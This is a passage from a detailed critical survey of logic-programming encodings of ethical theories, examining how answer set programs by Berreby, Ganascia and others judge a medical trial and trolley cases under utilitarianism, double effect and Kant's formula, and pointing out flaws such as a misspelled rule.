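| Kant's formula of the end in itself | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Double effect | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Act utilitarianism applies the same rule in both cases, but picks Gamma in one and Alpha in the other only because the definition of the good changes. Under the right to life, everyone who survives counts as a good result, so the total is always 100 minus twice the number of deaths, and curing a patient is worth no more than leaving them ill. Withholding treatment would score 100, higher than any of the three treatments, but it is not one of the doctor's options.

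This is a strange account of the right to life, since a treatment that killed 20 people and cured nobody would also pass the test for purely harmful acts. *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, a longer French version that Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia published in 2018, changed the definition so that a right protects a state, such as being alive. An event is bad if it ends that state and good if it restores it, and preventing a bad event also counts as good.

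The French version does not rerun the trial with rights, but one can work out the totals. With only a right to life, they are −20, −25 and −30, because a cure does not restore a life and so does not count. Act utilitarianism still picks Alpha, but the benefits no longer outweigh the costs for any treatment. Adding an equally weighted right to health makes cures count again and restores the totals of −5, 5 and 20, so act utilitarianism picks Gamma again.

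The totals by helpfulness also involve a questionable assumption. Berreby and colleagues call them the net gain in lives saved, but the disease is described as hard to live with, and the unchanged patients survive it. A cure therefore need not save a life, and few people would think that curing one patient makes up for killing another. Suppose instead that a death counts k times as much as a cure. The totals are then:

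- Alpha: 15 − 20k
- Beta: 30 − 25k
- Gamma: 50 − 30k

Gamma has the highest total when k is below 3.5, and Alpha does when k is above that. Beta never has the highest total. If a death counts even twice as much as a cure, all three totals are negative. The French version lets the programmer set separate weights for doing good and doing harm, but the weights are equal in its own runs of the trial.

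### How the description of events affects the verdict

The French version also describes the trial in more detail. The disease has six variants, and each treatment cures some variants and kills patients with others. The 100 patients form 20 groups of five, and each group's death is a separate event. The numbers of cured, dead and unchanged patients are the same as before.

The principle of least bad consequence nevertheless gives a different result. In 2017, all the deaths from a treatment counted as a single event, so Alpha's worst consequence was 20 deaths and Gamma's was 30. Now the worst consequence of every treatment is the death of one group of five, so all three are permissible. Berreby and colleagues point this out and add a second version of the principle that totals the harm from each action. This version again permits only Alpha.

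Under this principle, the way the action model divides deaths into events determines whether the number of deaths matters, even though the action model is supposed to contain no ethics. Berreby and colleagues see some merit in the version that ignores the number, because it resembles the idea of making the worst-off person as well off as possible.

As printed, the French rule would still permit the three deadly treatments if another treatment cured one variant and killed nobody. Berreby and colleagues claim that the principle would then permit only that other treatment. But the rule compares only events that have a weight for harm, and a cure has none, so the program cannot derive that a death is worse than a cure. The 2017 rule does not have this problem, because it gives good events a weight too.

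The causal model can affect verdicts as well. In the French version of the trolley problem, pushing the onlooker kills one person and turning the switch kills two, while either action saves the five on the main track. Counting prevented deaths as good, the push scores 5 − 1 = 4 and the switch 5 − 2 = 3, so both pass the test of benefits against costs and act utilitarianism picks the push. The 2017 causal model has no relation for prevention. With that model, the scores would be −1 and −2, and both actions would fail the test of benefits against costs. (These scores also come from applying the rules by hand.)

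### Does the rule-utilitarian module universalize anything?

Rule utilitarianism judges an act by the consequences of everyone adopting the rule behind it. Berreby and colleagues quote a passage to this effect that uses the word "universalization". In their 2017 program, all three treatments fall under one rule, that of giving "uncertain cures". The treatments' helpfulness weights add up to −5 + 5 + 20 = 20, which isn't negative, so all three are permissible, including Alpha, which kills more people than it cures.

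This sum doesn't seem to involve universalization. Each simulation has one doctor giving one treatment to one group of patients, and none shows what would happen if doctors in general followed the rule. Ganascia's Kantian program at least copies the householder's maxim to everyone else before it checks the result. If every hospital used Gamma, for example, patients might start to avoid hospitals, but adding up the three listed treatments can't show that.

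The sum also depends on which actions the programmer lists. Suppose a fourth uncertain cure killed 30 patients and helped nobody. The sum would fall to −10, and the program would forbid all four treatments, including Gamma, even if no doctor intended to use the fourth.

The French version uses two rules. The first is not to support animal testing, and choosing Alpha follows it because nobody has tested Alpha on animals. The second is not to use experimental treatments, and choosing Beta or Gamma follows it because both have been through clinical tests. The first rule has a sum of −5 and the second a sum of 25, so the program forbids Alpha and permits Beta and Gamma.

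Berreby and colleagues then add respect for the dead as a value, which the transplants violate. Gamma's total drops from 20 to −10, and the sum for its rule drops to −5. The program now forbids Beta too, although Beta involves no transplants and still cures more people than it kills. This leaves no permissible option. A rule utilitarian would hardly agree, because the theory forbids breaking useful rules, and by this calculation neither rule is useful.

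Sarmiento and colleagues later described the 2017 principle as forbidding an action if another action's rule would produce more utility when universalized. That description is closer to what philosophers mean by rule utilitarianism, but the 2017 code only checks whether each sum is below zero and doesn't compare rules.

### Comparing actions or judging each alone

Berreby and colleagues distinguish theories that judge an action relative to the alternatives from theories that judge it on its own. Least bad consequence and act utilitarianism are relative, while weighing benefits against costs, the ban on purely harmful acts, and codes of conduct are independent.

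The distinction matters when new options appear. If a fourth treatment cured 25 patients and killed nobody, the 2017 versions of act utilitarianism and least bad consequence would permit only that one, whichever treatment they had permitted before. Under benefits against costs, the verdicts on Alpha, Beta and Gamma would stay the same. Relative theories are therefore defeasible with respect to the list of options, and a programmer who leaves out a good option can make a mediocre one obligatory.

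The 2017 paper claims that relative theories yield a single permissible action, which is false when two actions tie for best. It also counts rule utilitarianism as relative, though that theory permits or forbids all the actions under a rule together. The French version is more careful and adds a second distinction, between selecting the best action and applying a fixed standard. Selecting the best action always leaves at least one permitted, whereas a fixed standard may forbid every action, as the code against killing does in the trial. Rule utilitarianism is relative because the other actions under a rule affect the sum, but its standard is fixed because the threshold remains zero.

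One can also order the theories by how demanding they are. A theory is more demanding than another if, in every case, everything it permits is also permissible under the other. For example, weighing good consequences against bad ones is more demanding than the ban on purely harmful acts, since an action with only bad consequences has a negative total.

The framework returns one verdict per theory but does not determine which theory the doctor should follow. With helpfulness as the good, the theories support nearly every combination of treatments.

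### Ranking the theories themselves

An architecture published a year earlier does produce a single decision. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, also separate the good from the right, but they divide each of them again:

- Value supports specify which acts express a value in which circumstances. Giving to a poor person expresses generosity.
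- Moral rules evaluate acts or values, as in "being honest with a liar is quite good".
- Ethical principles combine these evaluations with what the agent wants and is able to do.
- A preference order ranks the principles.

In the model of Cointe and colleagues, two agents can agree on what generosity is but disagree about when it is good. In the framework of Berreby and colleagues, an event that displays a value is automatically good. Cointe and colleagues' model also gives desires a separate role, so an agent can explain how it reconciled them with its morals. However, the model does not trace chains of consequences over time and has no degrees of rightness.

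One of their examples is a version of the murderer at the door. The murderer threatens to kill the householder too if he doesn't cooperate. The householder's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and he wants to avoid trouble. Cointe and colleagues evaluate his options under three principles:

| Option | Do what some moral rule or desire supports | Avoid what any moral rule forbids | Double effect |
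|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | yes | no | yes |
| Lie | yes | no | no |
| Refuse to answer | yes | yes | yes |

Refusing to answer is the only option that satisfies all three principles, so the householder would choose it however he ranked them. He ranks double effect first and the avoidance of forbidden acts second. Truth and refusal both satisfy double effect, and the second principle breaks the tie in favour of refusal. If he had to answer, as in Kant's essay, he would tell the truth under any ranking, because truth satisfies every principle that the lie satisfies and one more.

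The entries in the table matter more than the ranking, and some of them are debatable. Refusing to answer may get the householder killed, which would conflict with a rule to prevent murders, yet in the table the threat to him seems to count only as trouble he would like to avoid.

Cointe and colleagues mainly wanted agents to be able to judge each other. They illustrate this with an answer set program about Robin Hood, who believes that Paul is the only poor person around and concludes that he should give to Paul. When Little John gives to Peter instead, Robin judges him unethical. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. If Robin judges the gift again using Little John's beliefs, he finds it ethical.

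The first of these judgments uses a crude rule that makes any act unethical unless Robin himself would have chosen it. Under this rule, Little John would also have been unethical if he had waited. An agent could use an independent theory to distinguish wrong acts from those that are merely not the best. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* extends the approach to cooperation, with each agent using such judgments to form an image of how ethically the others behave.

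### ACE

The 2017 framework calculates the weight of an action by summing everything it leads to in its simulation, assuming that each simulation contains only one action. Bourgne, Sarmiento and Ganascia dropped this restriction in *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021). ACE, short for "Action-Causality-Ethics", can assess plans as well as single actions, and it allows several agents to act at once. It also represents omissions and specifies what extra information about the case the programmer has to provide for each ethical principle.

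When several agents act at once, a program can no longer attribute every later event to the action it is judging. Sarmiento and colleagues developed their version of the NESS test for use in ACE. They want to build ACE into artificial agents as an "ethical supervisor" that keeps the agents' actions within moral limits. In *Éthique et causalité*, Bourgne (2023) writes that the field aims to bring ethical considerations into the decisions of AI systems and to use AI to represent ethical reasoning. A supervisor serves the first aim, and comparisons such as the medical trial serve the second.

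Sarmiento and colleagues admit that existing programs are far from handling real cases. Their example is deciding whether to make a vaccine compulsory. The answer may change if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and may change radically if most of those people belong to one ethnic group. The 2017 weights can reflect the number of people harmed, but if each person counts equally, the total is the same whether the harm falls on one group or is spread across the population. The French version mentions that it would be more sensitive to how harm is distributed to add up the effects on each person separately and judge the action by how the worst-off person fares.

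## Using people as means and the doctrine of double effect

Two of the theories Berreby and colleagues ran on the medical trial restrict how a person may bring about a good result. Kant's formula of the end in itself, also called the Formula of Humanity, forbids treating anyone merely as a means. The doctrine of double effect requires weighing harms against benefits but forbids using harm as the means to the benefit.

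According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that one may kill an attacker in self-defence provided one does not intend to kill him. In a standard modern example, one bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while another attacks a military target and foresees that just as many civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn only the bomber who aims at the civilians.

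*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) uses two cases to distinguish double effect from Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. A man who has his leg amputated to survive uses a harm as a means, which double effect in its strict form never allows. But he does not treat himself merely as a means, since the operation is for his own benefit. In the second case, Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia. The gift harms nobody, so double effect permits it, but on Lindner and Bentzen's reading of Kant it is wrong because Alice's happiness is not part of Bob's goal. The amputation case is less clear because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a misinterpretation of double effect to think that intending harm is always wrong in itself.

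### The four conditions as rules

In their trolley program of 2015, Berreby and colleagues state the doctrine as four conditions on an action with both a good and a bad effect:

1. The action itself is good or indifferent.
2. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
3. The agent intends only the good effect.
4. The good effect is at least equivalent to the bad one.

An event is bad in this program if it ends a right, such as being alive, and good if it establishes one. Pushing the onlooker passes the condition on the action itself, because `push` only puts somebody on the track. Berreby and colleagues say that lying, by contrast, is wrong by nature. Their code can't express this directly, since it evaluates an action only by its effects on rights. A lie would pass unless the programmer added something like a right to the truth, which is Constant's idea and not Kant's. *Understanding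 a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) avoids this limitation by letting the programmer assign a moral value to an action regardless of its effects.

Berreby and colleagues combine the conditions on means and intention, because they consider using an event as a means equivalent to intending it. An action can have a bad effect by causing a bad event or by preventing a good one, and the reverse is true of good effects. The program therefore has four rules, each of which forbids an action that fits one row:

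| The action | The event it causes or prevents |
|---|---|
| causes a bad event | causes a good event |
| causes a bad event | prevents a bad event |
| prevents a good event | prevents a bad event |
| prevents a good event | causes a good event |

As printed, the rules about preventing a good event can never apply. The program derives that an event causes or prevents something only if the event occurs, and a prevented event does not occur. These rules also seem to have their conditions reversed. If an action prevents a good event that would have caused another good event, it brings about two losses and no benefit. Preventing a good event counts as a bad means to a good end only if that event would have caused something bad or prevented something good.

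The proportionality condition forbids an action if a bad effect involves more people than a good one. It too needs four versions to cover both causing and preventing.

### The switch and the push

Turning the switch prevents the train from hitting the five people on the main track but causes it to hit and kill the one person on the side track. The five survive because the train has left the main track, not because the one person dies. One death is also fewer than five, so the program permits turning the switch.

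The push causes a crash into the onlooker, and that crash stops the train before it reaches the five. It therefore breaks this rule, shown in shortened form:

```
imp(A) :- occurs(A,T), cons(A,D), prevents(D,E), bad(D), bad(E).
```

In the only answer set, the agent turns the switch. If five people stand on the side track and one on the main track, Berreby and colleagues report that the switch becomes impermissible because more people would die. The push also remains impermissible, which they don't mention. Since the agent must either turn the switch or push, the program then has no answer set, although the agent could leave the train alone.

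Working through the rules by hand gives two other results. The test of proportion compares events two at a time, so if six people stood on the side track in three groups of two, the program would compare each group's two deaths separately with the five and permit the switch. The program would also permit the switch if the agent could stop the train harmlessly with a brake. But the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version of the doctrine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, says that anyone who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so.

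### The loop and the problem of closeness

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, covered six versions of the trolley problem. In each, one man dies if the agent saves five. The judgments are those that the legal scholar John Mikhail found to be widely shared:

| Case | What saves the five | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | a switch sends the trolley to a side track, where it kills the man | permissible |
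| Footbridge | the agent shoves the man in front of the trolley | impermissible |
| Loop track | a switch sends the trolley to a loop, where hitting the man slows it | impermissible |
| Man in front | a heavy object on the side track slows the trolley, with the man in front of it | permissible |
| Drop man | a switch drops the man from a bridge into the trolley's path | impermissible |
| Collapse bridge | a switch collapses the bridge, with the man on it, into the trolley's path | permissible |

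Pereira and Saptawijaya's program labels a killing `i_kill` (intentional) if a human being stops or slows the trolley and `ni_kill` if an inanimate object does. A constraint then forbids intentional killing. Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer has specified which killings are intentional. The objection holds for the bystander case, where the label is written in directly, but it is less fair to the other five cases, which share nearly the same pair of rules. However, these rules are about trolleys and would be useless in the medical trial.

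The 2015 program can handle the loop without such labels. In a variation worked out by hand, one adds a line that connects the side track to the main track:

```
effect(run(train,side(3)), on(train,main(4))).
```

The crash into the one person now blocks a route to the five, so the program derives that this crash prevents the crash into the five, and it forbids throwing the switch. But the train stops in the same place as before and never reaches the added piece of track.

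Pereira and Saptawijaya cite the philosopher Michael Otsuka's claim that most moral philosophers, unlike Mikhail's subjects, find turning the switch permissible in the loop case. Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect supports that view. She distinguishes acting in order to bring about a harm from acting because the harm will occur. Someone can turn the trolley onto the loop because it will hit the man there, without doing so in order to hit him. But someone who diverts the trolley onto an empty loop and then shoves a man onto it acts in order to make the trolley hit him.

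Pereira and Saptawijaya's program permits the first action and forbids the second. It uses two more labels, `standing_hitting` and `placing_hitting`, and a rule that counts only `placing_hitting` as intentional killing. The program reproduces Kamm's distinction but does not derive it from what the agent wants.

Another objection is that the agent who pushes the man could say that only the man's bulk was needed to stop the train and that his death was a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the death is so close to what the agent intends that the two are hard to separate. Delaney, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, finds this closeness difficult, if not impossible, to state precisely.

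The 2015 program avoids the problem only because a single event, `crash`, both stops the train and kills the man. Suppose the programmer replaces `crash` with two events, a collision that stops the train and a later death from the injuries. The rules then permit the push, even though the story is the same, because neither event both ends a right and prevents something.

Warren Quinn proposed a different test, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An act fails it if the agent deliberately involves a person in something to further a purpose through that involvement, and the person is harmed as a result. The push would fail however one separates the collision from the death. Quinn thought such harm could be permissible, but that it needed a greater benefit to justify it.

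### The 2017 rule for Kant's formula

The framework that Berreby and colleagues published in 2017 also includes a rule for Kant's formula. Without the simulations and times, it is:

```
imp(kant,A) :- cons(A,E), effect(E,involves(X)), not aim(A,E).
```

An action is impermissible if it causes an event that involves people and is not the action's aim. In the medical trial, the doctor aims only to cure, but all three treatments also kill patients, so the rule forbids them all.

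That seems a reasonable result for a principle about respecting persons, but the rule would also forbid a better treatment, not discussed in the paper, that cures 99 patients, kills nobody and leaves one patient unchanged. The program represents being left unchanged as an event that involves the patient, and this event is not the doctor's aim. Nobody would say that the doctor used that patient, so the rule forbids affecting people unintentionally rather than using them merely as a means.

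The rule is also too permissive. It permits a murder if the murderer's aim is to kill someone and the killing is the only event in the case that involves a person. This happens because the code checks whether what happens to the person is an aim, whereas Kant's formula requires treating the person as an end.

### Lindner and Bentzen's two readings of "means"

Lindner and Bentzen avoid both of these results by considering whom the goal benefits. Their models list the available actions, their consequences, the goals of each action and the people involved. A further list records which actions and consequences affect each person, and whether positively or negatively. With these lists, they define:

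- **End:** an action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects the person positively and none affects the person negatively.
- **Means, Reading 1:** an action treats a person as a means if the action, or something it causes, affects the person and helps to cause a goal.
- **Means, Reading 2:** an action treats a person as a means if any of its direct consequences affects the person.

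An action is permissible if it treats everyone whom it treats as a means as an end too. For the set of people P and reading N, the condition is:

⋀ₚ∈P (Meansₙ(p) → End(p))

"Cause" here means a but-for cause, so the definitions don't handle cases where another cause would have produced the same result. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge this and give the example of shooting someone who is already dying of poison.

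The two readings give different verdicts on the trolley case. Reading 1 permits turning the switch because the five would still be safe if the person on the side track survived, so that person does not count as a means. Reading 2 forbids it because the switch affects that person and none of the goals benefits them. Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "using someone", but they leave the choice to the modeller.

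They also tested the definitions on Kant's own examples and a few others:

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide to escape pain | impermissible | the act affects Bob, but his death cannot benefit him |
| Amputation to survive | permissible | survival benefits Bob |
| Flowers for Alice to please Celia | impermissible | the goal does not include Alice's happiness |
| Borrowing $100 with no intention of repaying it | impermissible | the goal harms the lender |
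| Not rescuing a drowning woman | permissible | Bob does not use her |

For the drowning case, Lindner and Bentzen add a principle that the agent should choose the permissible action whose goals benefit the most people. Under this principle, Bob must rescue the drowning person. They find no satisfactory way to represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents, because laziness and hard work both benefit Bob in their model.

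The verdict on suicide depends on how the modeller describes the goal. Bob wants relief from pain, but the model lists his death as the goal. If the goal were freedom from pain and the model listed this as good for Bob, the case would have the same structure as the amputation, and the suicide would be permissible. Lindner and Bentzen would presumably reply that Bob can't benefit from a state in which he no longer exists. They may be right, but the modeller supplies that judgment to the program as an entry in a list. Olson similarly criticises their account for resting on an informal and subjective notion of what it is to affect someone.

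Their definitions are oddly demanding. By their own account, taking a taxi is permissible only if the passenger's goals include the driver's earning money. Someone who fights off a murderer must have a goal that is good for the murderer, such as his not going to jail. The same reasoning applies to the murderer at the door. If the lie affects him, the householder may tell it only with a goal that benefits him, such as sparing him a prison sentence.

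Korsgaard reached a different result from the same formula, because nobody can assent to being deceived. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) likewise explains that a false promise is wrong because it involves deception and lack of consent. Lindner and Bentzen's models do not represent consent, so their definitions would permit a doctor to trick a patient into a beneficial operation, because the doctor would count as treating the patient as an end.

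Lindner and Bentzen implemented their definitions in HERA, a Python library for moral reasoning in robots. Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describes Juno, a later re-implementation of HERA, and gives an example in which Juno applies double effect to a smart home's decision about an evacuation.

### Representing intention explicitly

Treating "intended" as equivalent to "used as a means" causes errors in both directions. If the agent turns the switch because he hates the man on the side track, the death is his goal but not a means to anything, so the 2015 program permits him to turn the switch. If he has no such motive but surgeons later use the dead man's organs to cure a patient, the program forbids turning it because the death has caused a good event, even if the agent knew nothing about the organs. Gamma fails double effect in the medical trial for the same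 reason. The 2017 program has a predicate for aims, but its double-effect rules do not use it.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, represent intention separately. They use the deontic cognitive event calculus, which adds operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation to the event calculus. For example, I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends φ at time t. A theorem prover called ShadowProver checks whether an action satisfies these conditions:

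- The action is not forbidden.
- Its net utility exceeds a chosen threshold.
- The agent intends at least one good effect.
- The agent intends no bad effect.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

Their informal statement also includes the condition that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but they leave it out of the program because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

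Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that ordinary logic is unsafe for mental states. Suppose an agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but not that Moe is. If Moe owns the knife and we treat knowledge as an ordinary predicate, we can substitute "Moe" for "the owner of the knife" and derive that the agent knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the assumption. The 2015 trolley program avoids this problem only because it does not represent what the agent knows or intends.

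To decide whether a harm is a means, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system removes everything in the program that mentions the people and objects involved in the harm. If the good effect then disappears, the harm was a means. Without the man on the side track, the trolley still turns away from the others, so his death is a side effect. Without the man whom the agent pushes, the trolley hits the others, so the harm to him is a means. This test resembles Quinn's idea because it removes the person and not just the death, so separating the collision from the death would not change the result. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the test is far from perfect and becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same objects, as when a bat hits a window and the window breaks.

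Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the system on a switch case and a push case, each with two people to save and one who would die. Simulating either case took about a second. The system permitted the switch and rejected the push, as intended. However, the printed formula for net utility would not give this result. It adds the utilities of the facts an action starts and subtracts those of the facts it ends, with −1 for each death and 0 for everything else. Turning the switch starts one death and ends none, so its total is negative. They also simulated what happens without the action, so they presumably compared the two outcomes.

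The conditions on intention did not affect these verdicts, because both actions met them. Because the agent ought to save the two people and believes that it ought to, the system derives that it intends to save them. The system has no rule that an agent who intends an end also intends the means, so even the agent who pushes a man in front of the trolley does not count as intending his death.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their system also covers triple effect, which they describe as allowing harm as a means if the agent does not intend it. But dropping their condition on means and keeping the one on intention would make the system permit the push, which Kamm's principle forbids. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) comes closer to the ordinary idea of intention. It defines intention so that an agent who intends an outcome also intends the necessary steps towards it, but not accidental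 side effects. For example, a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to acquire the beans.

Explicit intentions matter more when two agents do the same thing for different reasons. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems, each of which must hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, so only the other complies with double effect. Telling them apart requires access to each system's intentions, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say can't be derived from its utilities alone. For example, winning a million dollars has high utility, but few people intend to win it.

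A programmer who enters intentions by hand may enter a moral judgment with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. If someone diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower, we may say that they intended his death, but we may not say this of someone who diverts it to save five people, even though his death is not a means in either case.

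T. M. Scanlon and others deny that intentions affect permissibility in the way double effect requires. On their view, the agent who turns the switch out of hatred reasons badly but may still do something permissible. That view would support the 2015 program's verdict on him, but not its verdict on the organ donor.

Self-sacrifice is difficult for all three approaches. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others is a traditional example of permissible double effect, on the grounds that he merely foresees his own death. Shelly Kagan replies that we would say someone who shoved the soldier onto the grenade intended the harm, and that we should say the same of the soldier. When applied to an onlooker who jumps in front of the trolley, the rules give a result closer to Kagan's description. The 2015 program derives that the fatal crash prevents another crash. Under Lindner and Bentzen's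 definitions, no goal benefits the onlooker, and in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system, the others die without the onlooker. All three therefore forbid the jump. To permit it, each would need an exception for harms that people choose to accept themselves.

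## What defeasible rules gain and what they cost

An exception for self-sacrifice ought to be easy to add, since the Paris group chose ASP for the way it handles exceptions. Their argument for that choice has four steps:

1. Moral rules have exceptions.
2. In classical logic, one can't add an exception without rewriting the rule.
3. With negation as failure, one can.
4. ASP has negation as failure, so it is well suited to ethics.

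In 2015, Berreby and colleagues used theft as an example of nonmonotonic ethical reasoning, since we may judge a theft differently once we learn what alternatives the thief had or what extenuating circumstances there were. They also considered the doctrine of double effect nonmonotonic, because it prohibits harmful actions in general but permits some of them.

### Do moral rules have exceptions?

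Kant allowed no exceptions, at least for lying, and Ganascia's encoding of his test has none either. Particularists object to defeasible rules for the opposite reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, they think that the moral status of an action depends on how its relevant features combine in a particular context, not on principles. On their view, exceptions to principles are common, and exceptions to exceptions are not unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a more cautious version, on which some principles may exist but a morally sensitive person would not need them. On either version, a programmer listing exceptions has no reason to expect to finish.

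Ganascia suggested that default rules with justified exceptions might overcome the opposition between particularists and generalists, who believe in moral principles. He cited the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen for the view that ethical rules are default rules. But Väyrynen's position in *Particularism and Default Reasons* (2004) is different. He agrees that principles can tolerate exceptions, but he is a generalist and prefers the term "defeasible reason" to "default reason". In a note, he also mentions a problem with reading "birds fly" as a default rule of inference. Such a rule can't be true or false, whereas "birds fly" seems true. The same objection would apply to "lying is wrong".

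In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, Väyrynen holds that the exceptions to a principle depend on its "normative basis", which is whatever explains why the principle holds. Väyrynen compares two toy theories of why there is a reason not to lie. One is that lying undermines useful practices such as trusting people's word, and the other is that the hearer has a right to the truth. Both can explain why players may lie in the board game Diplomacy, since lies in the game need not damage trust outside it, and the players have agreed to a game that involves lying. The rights theory also excuses a lie to a death squad agent looking for one's daughter.

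One could write the two theories as follows, in an encoding that is not Väyrynen's:

```
wrong(X) :- lie(X), undermines_trust(X).
wrong(X) :- lie_to(X,H), right_to_truth(H).
```

Neither rule contains `not` or a list of exceptions, which is a partial answer to the particularists. But the program still has to determine who has a right to the truth, and it will usually have to presume something:

```
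right_to_truth(H) :- hearer(H), not dangerous(H).
```

The `not` is now in an assumption about hearers instead of in the moral rule. Väyrynen's earlier paper shows why the two should be kept separate. He imagines a "Nasty World" in which people are so deceitful that they normally obtain promises by manipulation. A promise there would still be a reason to act unless someone had manipulated the person who made it, but nobody could presume that a given promise was free of manipulation.

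A default rule in ASP combines a moral claim with a presumption about the facts. Ganascia introduces his case with a friend hidden from the Gestapo in occupied France. A program that told the truth to every caller not shown to be dangerous could easily give the friend away, even if its moral principle was correct.

### What classical logic can do

Classical logic can state exceptions as long as one can list them. If a lie is excusable only when told to a murderer or as part of a game, the rule is:

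∀x (lie(x) ∧ ¬toMurderer(x) ∧ ¬inGame(x) → wrong(x))

Anyone who discovers a third excuse has to replace this formula. To prove that a lie to a neighbour is wrong, one also has to establish that the neighbour is not a murderer and that nobody is playing a game. The ASP version avoids both problems:

```
wrong(X)   :- lie(X), not excused(X).
excused(X) :- to_murderer(X).
excused(X) :- in_game(X).
```

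Adding a new excuse takes one more line, and the lie to the neighbour can be judged wrong without any information about murderers or games. One could also define "excused" in classical logic, but the definition would have to list every excuse and state that there are no others, and one would have to rewrite it whenever the list grew.

If the list of exceptions is complete and all the facts are known, the ASP and classical versions of a rule give the same verdicts. Classical logic can therefore state any exception that ASP can, but ASP makes exceptions easier to add and lets a program reach a verdict when information is missing.

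### Did the trolley program need ASP?

Berreby and colleagues concede that the trolley program did not need ASP. They justify using it by the extensions they planned, especially ethical plans of action. Dyoub and colleagues say that an ASP program without constraints or cycles through negation coincides with a program in Prolog, an older logic programming language. Prolog also has negation as failure, so the argument from exceptions supports logic programming in general.

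The trolley program contains a choice between the switch and the push, and constraints that delete answer sets. In Prolog, one could instead run the program once for each action. The program would need some rewriting, because the rule that consequences of consequences are also consequences starts by calling itself, which can make plain Prolog loop forever.

The 2017 framework depends on ASP even less. Its printed rules contain no choices or constraints and, once grounded, no loops through `not`, so they produce exactly one answer set. Ganascia's Aristotelian program uses ASP more, because half of its answer sets resolve the conflict in favor of telling the truth and half in favor of lying.

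### Four uses of "not"

The programs use negation as failure for at least four purposes, shown here with shortened rules:

| Purpose | Rule | What the programmer need not do | If information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts persist | `holds(P,T+1) :- holds(P,T), not clipped(P,T)` | list everything that an event leaves unchanged | the fact still holds |
| Exceptions defeat duties | `principle(truth,H) :- hearer(H), not undeserving(H)` | rewrite the duty for each exception | the duty applies |
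| Acts are permissible unless shown wrong | `per(A) :- act(A), not imp(A)` | state when each act is permissible | the act is permissible |
| Harms are absent unless listed | `good(E,X,M) :- right(M), involves(E,X), not violates(E,M)` | list the rights that each event respects | the event is good |

Only the rule about duties matches the argument that moral rules have exceptions. Persistence is a usually safe assumption about how the world works. The last two rules permit an action when the program has no information that it is wrong.

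Every theory of the right in the 2017 framework permits whatever it does not forbid. The advantage is that each theory gives a verdict on every action, but it also permits actions it was never meant to cover. The doctrine of double effect, for example, concerns actions with both good and bad effects. Unless an action is bad in itself, the 2015 rules forbid it only if a harm serves as a means to a benefit or outweighs one. Working through the printed rules by hand shows that, if nobody is on the main track, the program permits the agent to push the onlooker in front of the train, because the push is not bad in itself and the death brings no benefit. In their 2017 paper, Berreby and colleagues remark that the doctrine does not address purely harmful actions and should be combined with a principle that does.

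The default about harms causes a similar problem, because negation as failure treats an event as violating no right whenever the program can't derive a violation. Berreby and colleagues argue that an event either violates a right or does not, and that negation as failure makes this "excluded middle" explicit, but the law of excluded middle doesn't determine which of the two is true.

In the medical trial, a single line specifies that killing violates the right to life. If the programmer forgot it, each death would count as a good event, and all three treatments would score 100 out of 100. Weighing benefits against costs, act utilitarianism and double effect would then permit all three. If the programmer forgot the corresponding line in the version based on helpfulness, deaths would be neutral, because the rule for values has no `not`. The totals would be 15, 30 and 50, so the deadliest treatment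 would still come out best. (These results also come from applying the rules by hand.)

Under negation as failure, missing information can make an action forbidden or permitted, depending on which statement the programmer puts after `not`. The 2017 rule for Kant's formula forbids an action that affects someone unless the effect is listed as an aim, so forgetting to list an aim can make a harmless action impermissible. The ban on purely harmful acts forbids an action with a bad consequence unless the program can derive a good one.

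### A misspelled prohibition

The 2017 paper contains an accidental example of permission by default. The rule for double effect should forbid actions whose costs exceed their benefits. The relevant lines, slightly shortened, are:

```
imp(benCosts,A) :- weightAct(A,N), N < 0.
imp(dde3,A)     :- imp(benefitsCosts,A).
```

The first line defines `benCosts`, but the second uses `benefitsCosts`, which no rule defines. The program can therefore never derive `imp(dde3,A)`, so the condition on costs never forbids an action. Another rule permits any action that none of the three double-effect conditions forbids.

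The misspelling affects one verdict in the published tables. When helpfulness defines the good, treatment Alpha has a total of −5, so double effect should forbid it, as the table reports. The printed rules permit it, because Alpha breaks neither of the other two conditions. The verdicts on Beta and Gamma stay the same. When the right to life defines the good, all three totals are positive, so the misspelling makes no difference.

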